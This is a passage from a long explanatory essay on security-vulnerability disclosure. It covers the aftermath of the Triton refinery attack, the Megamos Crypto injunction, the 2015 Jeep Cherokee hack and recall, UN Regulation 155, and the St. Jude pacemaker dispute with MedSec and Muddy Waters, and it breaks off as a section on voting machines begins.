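FireEye's first report described the victim only as a critical infrastructure organisation. CyberScoop reported in January 2018 that it was a Saudi oil and gas facility partly owned by Aramco, and E&E News named it as Petro Rabigh in March 2019. The US indictment unsealed in 2022 still did not name the refinery, according to Hart Energy.

Security companies normally keep their clients' names private, and a client that expected publicity might hesitate to call for help. E&E News's sources asked for anonymity because investigators were still pursuing an active group. Engineers elsewhere could check their keys without knowing the victim's name, so withholding it did them little harm. But without the name, outsiders could not easily ask what had happened at the plant before August.

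FireEye also held back what it knew about the attackers at first. It published its findings in October 2018, after a German news organisation had obtained a private analysis. *TRITON Attribution* (2018) linked the intrusion to a Russian government research institute. Jon DiMaggio of Symantec warned that investigators lose a source when they publish such findings, because attackers stop using the equipment that exposed them. But he did not object to FireEye's decision. FireEye had evidence that the institute followed the public discussion, because someone had read reports about Triton from an internet address registered to the institute.

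Naming the institute was useful mainly to governments. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2020. On 24 March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of one of its employees, Evgeny Gladkikh. The indictment described both emergency shutdowns and accused the conspirators of researching similar American refineries between February and July 2018 and trying unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them.

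### Whether anyone reused the code

No other group is known to have used the published code to attack a plant. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) reported that FireEye had found an intrusion at a second facility. The intruders were the group behind the first attack, which did not need a leaked copy. Five years after the attack, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) still warned about that group and mentioned no imitators.

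This is only moderately reassuring. The June shutdown showed that engineers can mistake an attack on a safety controller for a fault, so someone may have tried the code without being detected. A group could also have learned from the code's design without copying it. The FBI thought attackers could build something similar for other makers' safety systems.

The benefits of publication are no easier to count. At the second facility, the intruders spent almost a year in the network before they reached the safety workstation, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*. Defenders who know the signs have many chances to catch an intruder in that time. Miller and colleagues published details of the group's tools and habits so that others could look for them. It is unclear whether the earlier warnings helped the American refining company in 2018.

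Publishing a warning did not ensure that plants acted on it. In March 2022, almost four years after Schneider released the corrected controller, the FBI reported that some plants were still using the vulnerable versions.

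## Cars from the 2015 Jeep hack to UN Regulation 155

In 2013 Volkswagen went to court to stop researchers from publishing a weakness in its car keys. Two years later, a magazine described how two researchers had taken control of a moving Jeep, and Fiat Chrysler began a recall of 1.4 million vehicles two days after the article appeared. Europe and Japan have since required carmakers to prove to a government authority that they manage hacking risks, but most of the evidence they submit is confidential.

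### Volkswagen v Garcia

An immobiliser stops a car from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. In the Megamos Crypto system, which Volkswagen and other carmakers used, the chip proves its identity by radio, using a cipher and a stored secret number. By Kerckhoffs's principle, only the number should have needed protection, but the makers kept the cipher secret too. The defence group Thales had developed the cipher, and the company EM made the chips.

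Flavio Garcia, a computer science lecturer in Birmingham, and Roel Verdult and Baris Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands wanted to test the system. The lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson described the researchers' method in an analysis that barnoldlaw (2013) reproduces at length. The researchers could have had a laboratory extract the cipher from a chip for about €50,000, but they instead bought Tango Programmer, a €1,000 tool for making car keys, and worked out the cipher from its software. They found that some keys used weak secret numbers, that keys were badly updated, and that the cipher itself had a design flaw. Only the design flaw led to a lawsuit, because the researchers wanted to print the cipher to explain that flaw.

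They told EM in November 2012 and planned to publish at the USENIX Security conference in August 2013. Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013, and sued. On 25 June, Mr Justice Birss of the English High Court granted an injunction to last until a full trial.

Because the order would restrict free speech, Volkswagen and Thales had to show that they would probably win at trial, and the judge thought they would. English law generally allows people to take apart a product they have bought to learn how it works, so the researchers could lawfully have analysed a chip. But the judge believed that the maker of Tango Programmer had probably obtained the cipher improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. According to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, he also gave more weight to the security of millions of cars than to academic freedom.

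A reader's comment on Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* quotes parts of the judgment that the ruling's critics tend to leave out. The judge wrote that he would have refused an injunction meant to save Volkswagen embarrassment. A redacted paper could still announce that the researchers had derived the cipher and that an attack existed. He was annoyed that the researchers had refused to remove even one definition when EM and Delphi, another supplier, asked them to in June. He called their appeal to "responsible disclosure" (an older name for coordinated disclosure) a self-justification.

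Carolina and Paterson thought the judge had misunderstood the term by overlooking the deadline. They said the usual wait was six weeks for software and six months for hardware, and these researchers had allowed nine months. They were also puzzled that he concluded so quickly that Tango's maker had misused a trade secret.

The judge had a better argument about the cars than about the researchers' conduct. Nine months is little time to replace chips in millions of keys. Tango had been on sale online since 2009, according to Bitdefender (2015), so a thief could already get the cipher. But he would still have had to find its flaw, which the paper would have revealed. The judge accepted that the researchers were not to blame for Volkswagen's late discovery. They had told the chip's maker, but the news took half a year to reach Volkswagen.

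Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, suspected that the companies mainly feared embarrassment. The music industry had threatened him over a similar paper in 2001. He argued that the injunction kept engineers from reading the paper's explanation of what had gone wrong and why. Verdult still spoke at the 2013 conference but could not discuss the flaw in the cipher, according to Communications of the ACM.

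The researchers eventually agreed with Volkswagen to remove one sentence, about a component of the chip's calculations, as The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015) reported. Verdult, Garcia and Ege presented the rest of *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* in August 2015. They had refused to cut one definition in June 2013, so the final agreement was close to a compromise available two years earlier. SOLV quotes the researchers as understanding that measures had been taken against the weak keys and the bad updates. The flaw in the cipher is harder to fix in cars already sold, because both the car and its keys need new parts.

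### The Jeep Cherokee

Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the consultancy IOActive spent about a year studying the Jeep Cherokee. Its touch-screen radio had a mobile phone connection and could also reach the network that links the car's brakes, steering and engine. Most of the dates below come from the chronology that Fiat Chrysler's American company, FCA US (2015), gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

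- **January 2014.** A firm testing the radio for Fiat Chrysler finds a communications port that accepts commands without checking who sent them. The radio's supplier, Harman, starts work on a correction, and newly built cars receive it from July.
- **October 2014 to May 2015.** Miller and Valasek report their findings to Fiat Chrysler privately, in stages. By May they have told the company that an attacker can reach the car over the mobile phone network.
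- **14 to 17 July 2015.** A company committee approves free software updates and letters to owners. Fiat Chrysler tells NHTSA on the 15th and releases the update on the 16th.
- **21 July.** Wired publishes its article. NHTSA asks for a safety recall the same day.
- **22 and 23 July.** Sprint, the network operator, blocks access to the open port, first in one test market and then nationwide.
- **23 July.** Fiat Chrysler files the recall, which it announces the next day.
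- **5 August.** Miller and Valasek explain the attack at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas.

For his Wired article, Andy Greenberg drove a Jeep on a highway while Miller and Valasek sat at their laptops miles away. They disabled its transmission and later its brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

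Critics had dismissed earlier car hacking because the attacker needed physical access to the car. Valasek and Miller (2015) set out to answer that objection in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. The paper describes the route into the car in detail but leaves out the altered chip software that let them send commands to the brakes and steering. That software had taken them months to write, and they expected anyone copying them to need months too. Sprint had already closed the long-range route by the time they published.

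### Which step caused the recall

Fiat Chrysler issued no recall while knowledge of the flaw remained private. It had known about the open port since January 2014, nine months before Miller and Valasek first contacted it. It fixed new cars but not older ones, and Claims Journal (2015) reported that it did not tell regulators for 18 months. A company spokesman said in its defence that it had learned exactly how the attack worked only in the month before the recall.

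The company said it had contacted NHTSA after the researchers told it they would publicise the flaw at Black Hat. It released the update three weeks before the talk, but owners had to download it onto a USB stick or visit a dealer, and the notice gave no sign that it was urgent. Valasek complained in Dark Reading's *Car Hacking Shifts Into High Gear* that the notice described an improvement to the radio without calling it a security fix. Owners whose radios worked well therefore had no reason to install it. On 22 July, Fortune (2015) criticised the company because it had still not issued a recall.

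The Wired article was probably the deciding factor in the recall. NHTSA had known of the flaw, and of the company's plan for a service bulletin, since 15 July at the latest, but it asked for a recall only on the day the article appeared. The company's chronology implies that Sprint had already removed the long-range danger before this request, but its dates show that Sprint began doing so a day later.

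Fiat Chrysler was also in a weak position to refuse. The Department of Transportation was already pursuing it for mishandling 23 earlier recalls of more than 11 million vehicles, and on 26 July NHTSA announced a $105 million civil penalty. A carmaker on better terms with the regulator might have resisted longer.

A company spokesman condemned "irresponsible disclosure of explicit 'how-to' information", but the Wired article had its effect without such information. Its readers learned that strangers could disable a Jeep's brakes from miles away, and few of them could have repeated the attack. The technical paper came out after the recall, so its publication cannot have caused the recall, although the company had known for weeks that the paper was coming.

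### A security flaw on a form for defects

American recall law dates from 1966 and deals with faults such as cracked axles. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety-related defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, tell the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. Dealers may not sell an affected new car until they have repaired it. NHTSA requires six quarterly reports on the manufacturer's progress and publishes the recall file.

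The deadline starts when the manufacturer decides that a defect exists. In FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), Fiat Chrysler wrote that it had not determined that the vulnerability was a defect, but would conduct a recall to protect its customers. Its letter to owners, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, nevertheless states that the company "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists", a sentence that federal rules require in every recall letter.

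The standard recall form was poorly suited to a software flaw. The company had to enter the share of recalled vehicles that had the defect, and it entered 1%. All the affected radios had the same kind of vulnerable software, so that figure made less sense than it would have for a bad batch of bolts. The company also reported no warranty claims, accidents or injuries connected with the problem. Unlike a cracked axle, a vulnerability may produce no such evidence until someone exploits it, perhaps in many cars on the same day.

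The public file still lists the models, names the supplier, and explains that a port was left open and that the radio's firewall failed to block connections from outside devices. Another carmaker could use it to check its own radios for the same mistakes, but it contains no instructions for an attacker. CERT/CC also published a notice about the flaw that referred readers to NHTSA's file and chronology.

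NHTSA then opened an investigation, as it might after a mechanical recall, to see whether the repair worked and whether other vehicles had the same problem. Fiat Chrysler discovered on 3 August that it had overlooked the Jeep Renegade, and it recalled another 7,810 vehicles. SC Magazine (2016) reported that the agency found the units Harman had sold to other carmakers were not vulnerable.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) describes 30 reports of thefts or odd behaviour that owners blamed on hacking. Owners submitted 26 of them after the Wired article, mostly about radios, navigation and air conditioning. NHTSA confirmed none as an attack. The publicity caused some false alarms, but very few among 1.4 million vehicles.

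The recall's progress is also public. According to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), the company had dealt with 38% of the vehicles by October 2015, 68% by January 2016 and almost 99% by July 2017. Sprint had protected all of them from long-range attack in two days, including the Renegades that nobody yet knew were affected. Plants with old controllers rarely have an outside company that can protect them this way.

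### American institutions after the recall

Carmakers announced plans for an information-sharing body in 2014, a year before the Wired article, and founded the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC) in August 2015. Its members exchange warnings about threats and vulnerabilities among themselves. Recall files are public, but they usually appear only after a company has agreed to a repair. Auto-ISAC members can warn one another earlier, and about weaknesses that never lead to a recall.

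The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from breaking the digital locks on copyrighted software, including software in a car they own. In October 2015, the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions every three years, exempted good-faith security research on cars, effective October 2016. To qualify, researchers had to obtain the car lawfully, obey other laws and work in a controlled setting designed to avoid harming anyone. Wired's test on a public highway would probably have failed the last condition.

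The exemption applies only to this part of copyright law, so it would not have helped Garcia and his colleagues, whom Volkswagen sued in England for breach of confidence. Carolina and Paterson had predicted that the injunction would discourage other researchers, especially newcomers to the field. *Above the Parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), a qualitative study of researchers' experiences of legal risk, found that overbroad anti-hacking laws deter legitimate work. A study of this kind can show why researchers abandon projects, but not how many they abandon.

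NHTSA published *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Modern Vehicles* in October 2016 and revised it in 2022. The nonbinding guidance advises carmakers to share information through Auto-ISAC, adopt a policy for receiving reports from outside researchers and keep records of how they handled each vulnerability.

In April 2016 the agency had also proposed criteria for judging whether a vulnerability creates an unreasonable safety risk and so counts as a defect. The criteria included the expertise and equipment an attacker would need, the time since the flaw's discovery and how easily people could learn about the system. Under these criteria, publishing an attack could make a recall more likely even though the car had not changed.

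### How UN Regulation 155 works

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually acts only when it suspects a problem. Countries that apply regulations under a 1958 United Nations agreement instead use type approval, in which a national authority examines a new model before the manufacturer may sell it. Other countries that apply the same regulation accept the result. UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, extended this system to cybersecurity for cars, vans, lorries and buses.

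A manufacturer must obtain two approvals. The first is a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to find and treat risks throughout a vehicle's life. The manufacturer has to show how it identifies and ranks risks, tests its protections, manages risks from suppliers, and watches for attacks and vulnerabilities once the cars are on the road. It must also show that it can deal with new ones "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

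The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type. It identifies the type's critical parts, assesses the risks to them and explains how it has reduced those risks. An annex lists seven groups of threats for it to consider, including those involving the manufacturer's servers, the car's communication channels and its software update process. The authority, or a testing organisation it has appointed, checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on high risks. The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is inadequate.

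After approval, the manufacturer must tell the authority at least once a year what its monitoring has found, including relevant information about new attacks, and confirm that the protections still work. The authority can demand a remedy if they don't, and can withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer's report or response is inadequate.

Under these rules, Fiat Chrysler would have had to assess the open port when its tester found it in January 2014. An authority should have heard about it within about a year, rather than 18 months later, when a conference was approaching. But the authority would have depended on the company's account, and the regulation would not have required either to tell owners.

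### What authorities share and what the public sees

A manufacturer can choose which country's authority to apply to, so a lenient authority could attract business. The regulation tries to prevent this by making authorities share their assessment methods and approvals with one another. At least 14 days before granting its first approval, an authority must upload its assessment methods and criteria to DETA, a secure database, and other authorities may comment on them. It must also upload each approval, with supporting documents, within 14 days of granting it. Authorities that disagree can take the dispute to a UN working party, which agrees on a common interpretation.

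The regulation does not require authorities to exchange the manufacturers' annual reports. An authority in one country could therefore know about a new kind of attack while another was approving a car vulnerable to it. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by publishing accident reports. Carmakers can warn one another through Auto-ISAC, but regulators have no general right to see what members share.

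The public can read the regulation and find out that a vehicle type has approval, but cannot see the risk assessments, test results or annual reports. The manufacturer gives the approval authority a formal set of documents and may keep more sensitive material itself, provided it lets inspectors see it. Authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. This resembles the confidential review of nuclear safety documents, except that applicants for new reactors in Britain and the United States must also provide a public version.

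Secrecy is easier to justify for a full risk assessment than for a recall file. The assessment lists every weakness the manufacturer could think of, including some it has decided to tolerate, and many cars stay on the road for 15 years or more. A recall file describes one weakness for which the company already has a repair. European countries also publish vehicle recalls, so a flaw that led to a recall there would become public in much the same way. Only the manufacturer and the authority know about flaws that the manufacturer repairs quietly or judges too small to repair.

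The regulation doesn't require authorities to publish even aggregate figures, such as how many attacks manufacturers reported, how long fixes usually took, or how many applications failed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether authorities often find fault with what manufacturers submit or mostly approve it.

The European Union made the regulation compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024, and Japan also applies it. An amendment has extended it to motorcycles. China has its own cybersecurity standard, which has been compulsory for new types since January 2026. The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement, but companies must still follow the regulation for any models they also sell in Europe.

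UN Regulation 155 has had its most visible effect on older designs. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the European Union in 2024 because adapting its electronics to the new rules would have cost too much, but kept selling it elsewhere. Without a public assessment, American buyers could not tell whether the Macan had a serious weakness or only lacked the paperwork and procedures that Europe now required.

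Outside researchers have kept finding flaws in cars from approved manufacturers. In July 2025 the security company PCA Cyber Security described four vulnerabilities, together called PerfektBlue, in Bluetooth software that Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Škoda used. A nearby attacker could combine them to run programs on a car's entertainment system. Volkswagen replied that an attacker would have to be within a few metres and could not reach the steering or brakes.

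PCA had told the software's maker, OpenSynergy, in May 2024, and OpenSynergy sent its customers a correction that September. But a fourth carmaker, which PCA did not name, told the researchers that OpenSynergy had never informed it. Volkswagen had learned of the Megamos flaw months late for a similar reason, and the regulation's rules on suppliers should make such communication failures rarer. The regulation's authorities may have asked the unnamed carmaker what happened, but they do not have to publish the answer.

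## The St. Jude Medical pacemaker dispute

In 2016 the security company MedSec found weaknesses in heart implants made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, rather than to St. Jude. Regulators later confirmed the most important weakness, but the repair carried a small risk for patients.

### From the implant to the server

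A pacemaker is a small computer in the chest that sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) can also give a much stronger shock to stop a deadly rhythm. St. Jude supplied patients with a bedside monitor called Merlin@home. It read the implant's data by radio and sent it by telephone or internet to a server that the patient's doctor could consult. Doctors used a separate machine in the clinic, called a programmer, to change an implant's settings or order a test shock.

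The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* (Cryptography Engineering) why such implants are hard to secure. Emergency doctors who have never met the patient may need to turn an implant off or order a shock within moments, so requiring a password could be fatal. Many makers instead design their implants to accept dangerous commands only after someone has held a wand within a few centimetres of the patient's chest.

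If an implant malfunctions, its maker must report any death, serious injury or dangerous fault to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days. The FDA puts these reports in a public database without the patients' names, so that doctors and other makers can look for patterns. Security vulnerabilities normally go through coordinated disclosure instead, which begins with a private report.

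A battery that runs down early could be a safety problem or a security problem, and the patient would notice no difference. Lithium clusters caused short circuits in the batteries of some St. Jude ICDs, and MedSec claimed that an attacker could drain a battery by radio.

### A bet on the share price

MedSec had spent 18 months studying devices from several companies, according to NetSec.News. About three months before publication, it approached Carson Block, founder of Muddy Waters. Block agreed to pay a licensing fee for the research and a percentage of any profits from the investment, Lincoln Daily News (2016) reported. Muddy Waters then sold St. Jude shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. St. Jude got no warning, according to MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back* (2016).

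Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* reproduces the opening part. Muddy Waters had watched MedSec demonstrate two attacks through altered home monitors. One made an implant malfunction, apparently by pacing the heart at a dangerous rate, and the other drained the implant's battery. The firm claimed that unskilled hackers could carry out such attacks from about 50 feet away, and in theory on a very large scale. It pointed out that anyone could buy a used monitor online for $35 or less.

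Muddy Waters also predicted that St. Jude would have to recall its implants and stop selling them for at least two years. The implants had brought in 46% of St. Jude's revenue in 2015. Muddy Waters withheld technical details that might help an attacker, and said it was giving a version of the report to the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security.

St. Jude's shares closed 5% lower that day. They had fallen by more than 8% at one point according to Healthcare Innovation's *Muddy Waters Report* (2016), or by as much as 10% according to Pressman's *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (2016). Investors apparently thought a two-year halt unlikely, although Abbott Laboratories' existing agreement to buy St. Jude for $25 billion probably supported the price.

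### Too little detail to check, too much to be safe

On 30 August a team at the University of Michigan challenged the evidence for the first attack. Muddy Waters had published a screenshot of error messages as proof that an ICD had malfunctioned. The team produced the same messages with a new ICD of the same model by leaving its leads unconnected, as they would be on a laboratory bench. Kevin Fu, the computer scientist who spoke for the group, compared this to blaming hackers for a keyboard that someone had forgotten to plug in.

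The team's experiment showed that the published evidence was weak, not that the implants were secure. As Fu said in the University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016), "We're not saying the report is false. We're saying it's inconclusive."

SecurityWeek observed that MedSec and Muddy Waters had made their claims hard to check by leaving out the details. Other critics thought they had published too much. In The Security Ledger's *The Big Short* (2016), the security specialist Josh Corman said that someone might be able to reproduce the flaws from the 30-page report alone. Both criticisms could be right, because a report may give a skilled attacker enough of a hint to find a flaw without giving a sceptical doctor proof that it exists.

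St. Jude sued both firms and three of their principals on 7 September, accusing them of false statements, false advertising and market manipulation. In its announcement, St. Jude Medical (2016) quoted the Michigan researchers' criticism of the evidence but omitted Fu's statement that they were not calling the report false.

In October the defendants responded with a 53-page report by Bishop Fox, a security firm that Muddy Waters had hired. Global News reported that Bishop Fox's experts had turned off an ICD's treatment and made the device deliver a shock that could cause cardiac arrest. They did this from three metres away and thought better equipment might extend the range to 30 metres.

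Green, a member of this team, wrote that it had confirmed the shocks by measuring the current at the implant's leads, which is much better evidence than a screenshot. The experts were working for one side, but their findings agree with those the FDA published later. They put the technical details in a public court filing, so St. Jude's attempt to defend its reputation led to more information about the flaw becoming public before there was a fix.

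No court decided whether the original report was defamatory. In 2017 the two sides argued publicly over a settlement proposal. Muddy Waters posted an excerpt from it on Twitter, and Abbott replied that the proposal's next sentence disclaimed any wish to interfere with government inquiries, according to the Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs*. Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017) reported that the suit was still running that September. Abbott had settled by April 2018.

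### What the FDA confirmed

On 9 January 2017 the FDA announced that someone could alter a Merlin@home monitor and use it to send commands to a patient's implant. In the notice, which Payne (2017) reprinted in *Class 1 Recall*, the agency said this could drain the battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks. It knew of no patient harmed this way. St. Jude released a software patch for the monitors the same day, 137 days after the Muddy Waters report.

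The FDA's findings supported MedSec's main claim, but not everything Muddy Waters had concluded from it. The US government advisory *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (CISA, 2017) rated the skill needed to attack the pacemakers as high, whereas Muddy Waters had spoken of low-level hackers. Green's team had repeated the attack on an ICD in less than three hours with cheap tools, but they used software that MedSec had written. Anyone starting from the published report would have had to write that software first.

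Green called an attack on many patients at once strictly hypothetical, because MedSec had not claimed that it could take over the monitors or St. Jude's servers remotely. In January 2017, however, the government described a flaw in the monitor's communications that a highly skilled attacker could exploit remotely, according to CISA.

St. Jude never had to stop selling its implants for two years. The FDA did classify the later pacemaker update as a recall, which RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, called the agency's first over a cybersecurity risk. But a doctor could install the update in a few minutes without removing the pacemaker.

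### Whether MedSec was right to bypass the maker

Alder reported that MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, justified the decision by saying that St. Jude had received numerous warnings and had not done enough in response. She thought publicity was the only way to make the company act. Muddy Waters cited a 2014 Department of Homeland Security investigation of the devices.

FDA inspectors visited St. Jude's plant in Sylmar, California, in February 2017, and the agency reported their findings that April in a warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017). St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment, dated 2 April 2014, but had not accurately incorporated the findings into its own risk ratings. As a result, it rated some risks as acceptable that the assessors had found inadequately controlled. The assessors had also warned that an attacker could exploit a universal unlock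 code built into the ICDs. St. Jude had included the code for emergencies and listed it as a safety measure but not as a hazard.

The inspectors found a similar gap in the monitor's testing. The monitor was supposed to open its network ports only to authorised equipment. St. Jude's engineers had checked that the ports opened for authorised equipment, but not that they stayed closed to everything else. The first test is enough to show that a product works, but showing that it is secure also requires the second.

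St. Jude had handled ordinary malfunctions no better. The FDA reviewed 42 of its analyses of failed batteries from 2011 to 2014. The battery supplier had repeatedly found evidence of a lithium short circuit, but St. Jude concluded that the cause "could not be determined" and left those cases out when it calculated how often the fault occurred. In November 2014 it told its managers and medical advisers that no death was directly related to the fault, although one patient had already died.

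St. Jude did not recall the ICDs until October 2016, and doctors implanted seven of them after the recall began. By the time of the warning letter, the fault had been linked to two deaths, according to Fox Business' *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators*. Abbott said that everything in the letter had happened before it completed its purchase of St. Jude in January 2017. The Department of Justice later announced that St. Jude had agreed to pay $27 million to settle allegations that it knowingly sold the defective devices.

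These findings support MedSec's low opinion of St. Jude. They also show a weakness in public adverse-event records, which depend on the maker's diagnosis. Doctors could have searched the database for lithium short circuits and missed the cases that St. Jude had labelled as unexplained.

The warning letter came out eight months after MedSec published, so MedSec could not have relied on it. But MedSec had other ways to put pressure on St. Jude. It could have reported the flaws to ICS-CERT, which also handled medical devices, and announced that it would publish after 90 days whatever St. Jude did. If St. Jude had ignored the report, MedSec would have had much better evidence of the company's inaction.

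The financial arrangement gave MedSec a reason not to report the flaws privately to St. Jude. A private report would have given St. Jude time to prepare a patch, and a flaw that already has a patch is unlikely to move a share price much. MedSec's income therefore depended on surprising the company. This weakens MedSec's claim that it chose its method for the patients' sake, though it doesn't make the findings less accurate. MedSec could reply that few people pay for 18 months of research into other companies' products.

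Publicity seems to have led to the repair. According to the FDA, St. Jude revised its risk assessment and wrote the monitor patch in response to an outside report dated 25 August 2016, the day Muddy Waters published. The company had held the 2014 assessment for more than two years without adequately controlling the risks. It also announced a medical advisory board on cybersecurity in October 2016, according to Fortune (2016).

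The FDA criticised St. Jude for releasing the patch too hastily, before the company had approved the matter for its own corrective-action process. St. Jude had not confirmed that the change was effective and did not harm the device.

St. Jude's chief executive, Michael Rousseau, accused the two firms of "unnecessarily frightening patients", according to NS Medical Devices. Patients learned of the danger more than four months before there was a patch and could do little about it in the meantime. Hemal Nayak, a cardiologist who was MedSec's medical adviser and a board member, recommended that his own patients unplug their monitors. Thomas Crawford, a cardiologist in Michigan, advised patients to keep using them because home monitoring lets doctors notice trouble early.

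The FDA agreed with Crawford and repeatedly said the devices' benefits outweighed the cybersecurity risk. Patients who left their monitors unplugged would also have missed the January patch, which was delivered through them. It is not known how many patients unplugged their monitors or whether doing so harmed any of them.

In 2017 Billy Rios, the founder of the security firm WhiteScope, published a study of heart devices and their monitors and programmers, some bought at auction for as little as $15. His firm found thousands of vulnerabilities. It described weaknesses common to the industry but did not name the makers or devices, RAPS reported. Patients had less reason to panic than in the St. Jude case, but doctors could not use the study to choose a safer implant, and no maker faced the same pressure.

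### The risk of repairing a pacemaker

The January patch changed only the monitors. On 29 August 2017, a year after the Muddy Waters report, the FDA announced an update for the pacemakers themselves. About 465,000 of them were in patients in the United States. After the update, any device trying to communicate with a pacemaker would have to prove it was authorised.

Patients had to visit a clinic for the update. For about three minutes the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute while a doctor or nurse replaced its software. In FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), the agency published the malfunction rates from St. Jude's earlier software updates. Applied to all 465,000 pacemakers, they imply the following numbers:

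| Malfunction | Published rate | Implied number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, so the old software reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

St. Jude had recorded no loss of diagnostic data in earlier updates. The numbers in the table were calculated on the assumption that every patient accepts the new update and that it behaves like the earlier ones. The rate for complete failure is probably the least certain, because it must be based on very few cases.

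If a complete failure during the update harms a patient as much as an attack would, and the update prevents all attacks, then the update is worthwhile when the patient's chance of being attacked over the remaining life of the pacemaker is more than 3 in 100,000. Across all the patients, that would mean at least 14 attacks, and the FDA knew of none.

This comparison probably makes the update look worse than it was. If a pacemaker fails during an update at a clinic, staff are there to help, while an attack could happen anywhere. And as with the Jeep, the absence of past attacks is weak evidence about future ones. But for an elderly patient whose pacemaker was due for replacement in a few months, the update may not have been worth even a small risk.

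The FDA therefore left the decision to doctors and patients. It recommended that they discuss the update at the next regular visit and consider the pacemaker's age and how much the patient depended on it. Patients who could not live without pacing might have the update in a hospital with a temporary pacemaker at hand. The agency and Abbott advised against removing the devices as a precaution, since surgery has risks too.

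Doctors could make this choice because the FDA published the failure rates, as safety engineers do for relief valves. The rates were of no use to an attacker. The security information was more restricted. The government's advisory named the models, described the possible effects, and noted that no working attack code was public.

The ICDs, which can give the most dangerous shocks, got their update last. The FDA announced it on 17 April 2018, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator*, almost 20 months after the Muddy Waters report. The update came with a warning system for the battery fault, so doctors could address the fault and the vulnerability in one visit.

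### Deadlines for makers

The FDA had been drafting guidance on vulnerabilities in devices already in use since before the dispute, and it issued the final version in December 2016. The guidance is not binding, but it offers makers an incentive to act quickly. A maker that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must normally file a report with the FDA within 10 working days. For a vulnerability that creates an unacceptable risk of harm to patients, the FDA said it would not enforce this duty if the maker met four conditions:

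- The maker knows of no death or serious injury connected with the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells customers, suggests temporary protections and plans a repair.
- Within 60 days, it fixes the vulnerability, checks the fix and distributes it.
- It belongs to an information-sharing body, such as the health sector's ISAC, and gives that body what it tells customers.

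St. Jude would have missed the 60-day limit for the monitors even if it had been counted from the Muddy Waters report rather than the 2014 assessment. The limit is hard to meet for an implant, because the maker has to test new software thoroughly and may need the FDA's approval. But customers should hear about the problem within 30 days even if the repair takes longer. A doctor could then watch a vulnerable patient closely, or choose another model for the next patient.

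In December 2022 Congress made part of this compulsory by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Since March 2023, a company applying to sell a new device that contains software and can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including coordinated disclosure. The company must also list the device's software components and provide updates on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones.

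In its June 2025 guidance, the FDA interprets internet connection broadly enough to include devices that communicate only by short-range radio, so a new pacemaker would normally qualify. The FDA also asks makers to measure how long they take to repair vulnerabilities and how long the repairs take to reach devices in use. In February 2026 it revised the guidance to match its new quality system regulation, without substantially changing the disclosure duties.

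Section 524B does not apply to a device already on the market unless its maker seeks permission for a change, and an implant can stay in a patient for ten years. The law also regulates only makers, so a company in MedSec's position could still sell its findings to an investor, though it would have more trouble arguing that the maker had no procedure for receiving them.

The US government has published many more advisories on medical devices since 2016 than before, and makers now report some of the flaws themselves. The guidance probably contributed, but more researchers also began to study medical devices in those years, partly because of the St. Jude case. A count of advisories cannot separate these causes. It also cannot show whether patients get repairs sooner. The repair times that the FDA requests would help show that, but makers submit them in confidential applications.

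## Voting machine source code

A voting machine that gives votes to the wrong candidate may go unnoticed, unlike an aircraft crash. Officials cannot check each vote with the person who cast it, because the secret ballot is designed to keep votes from being linked to voters.

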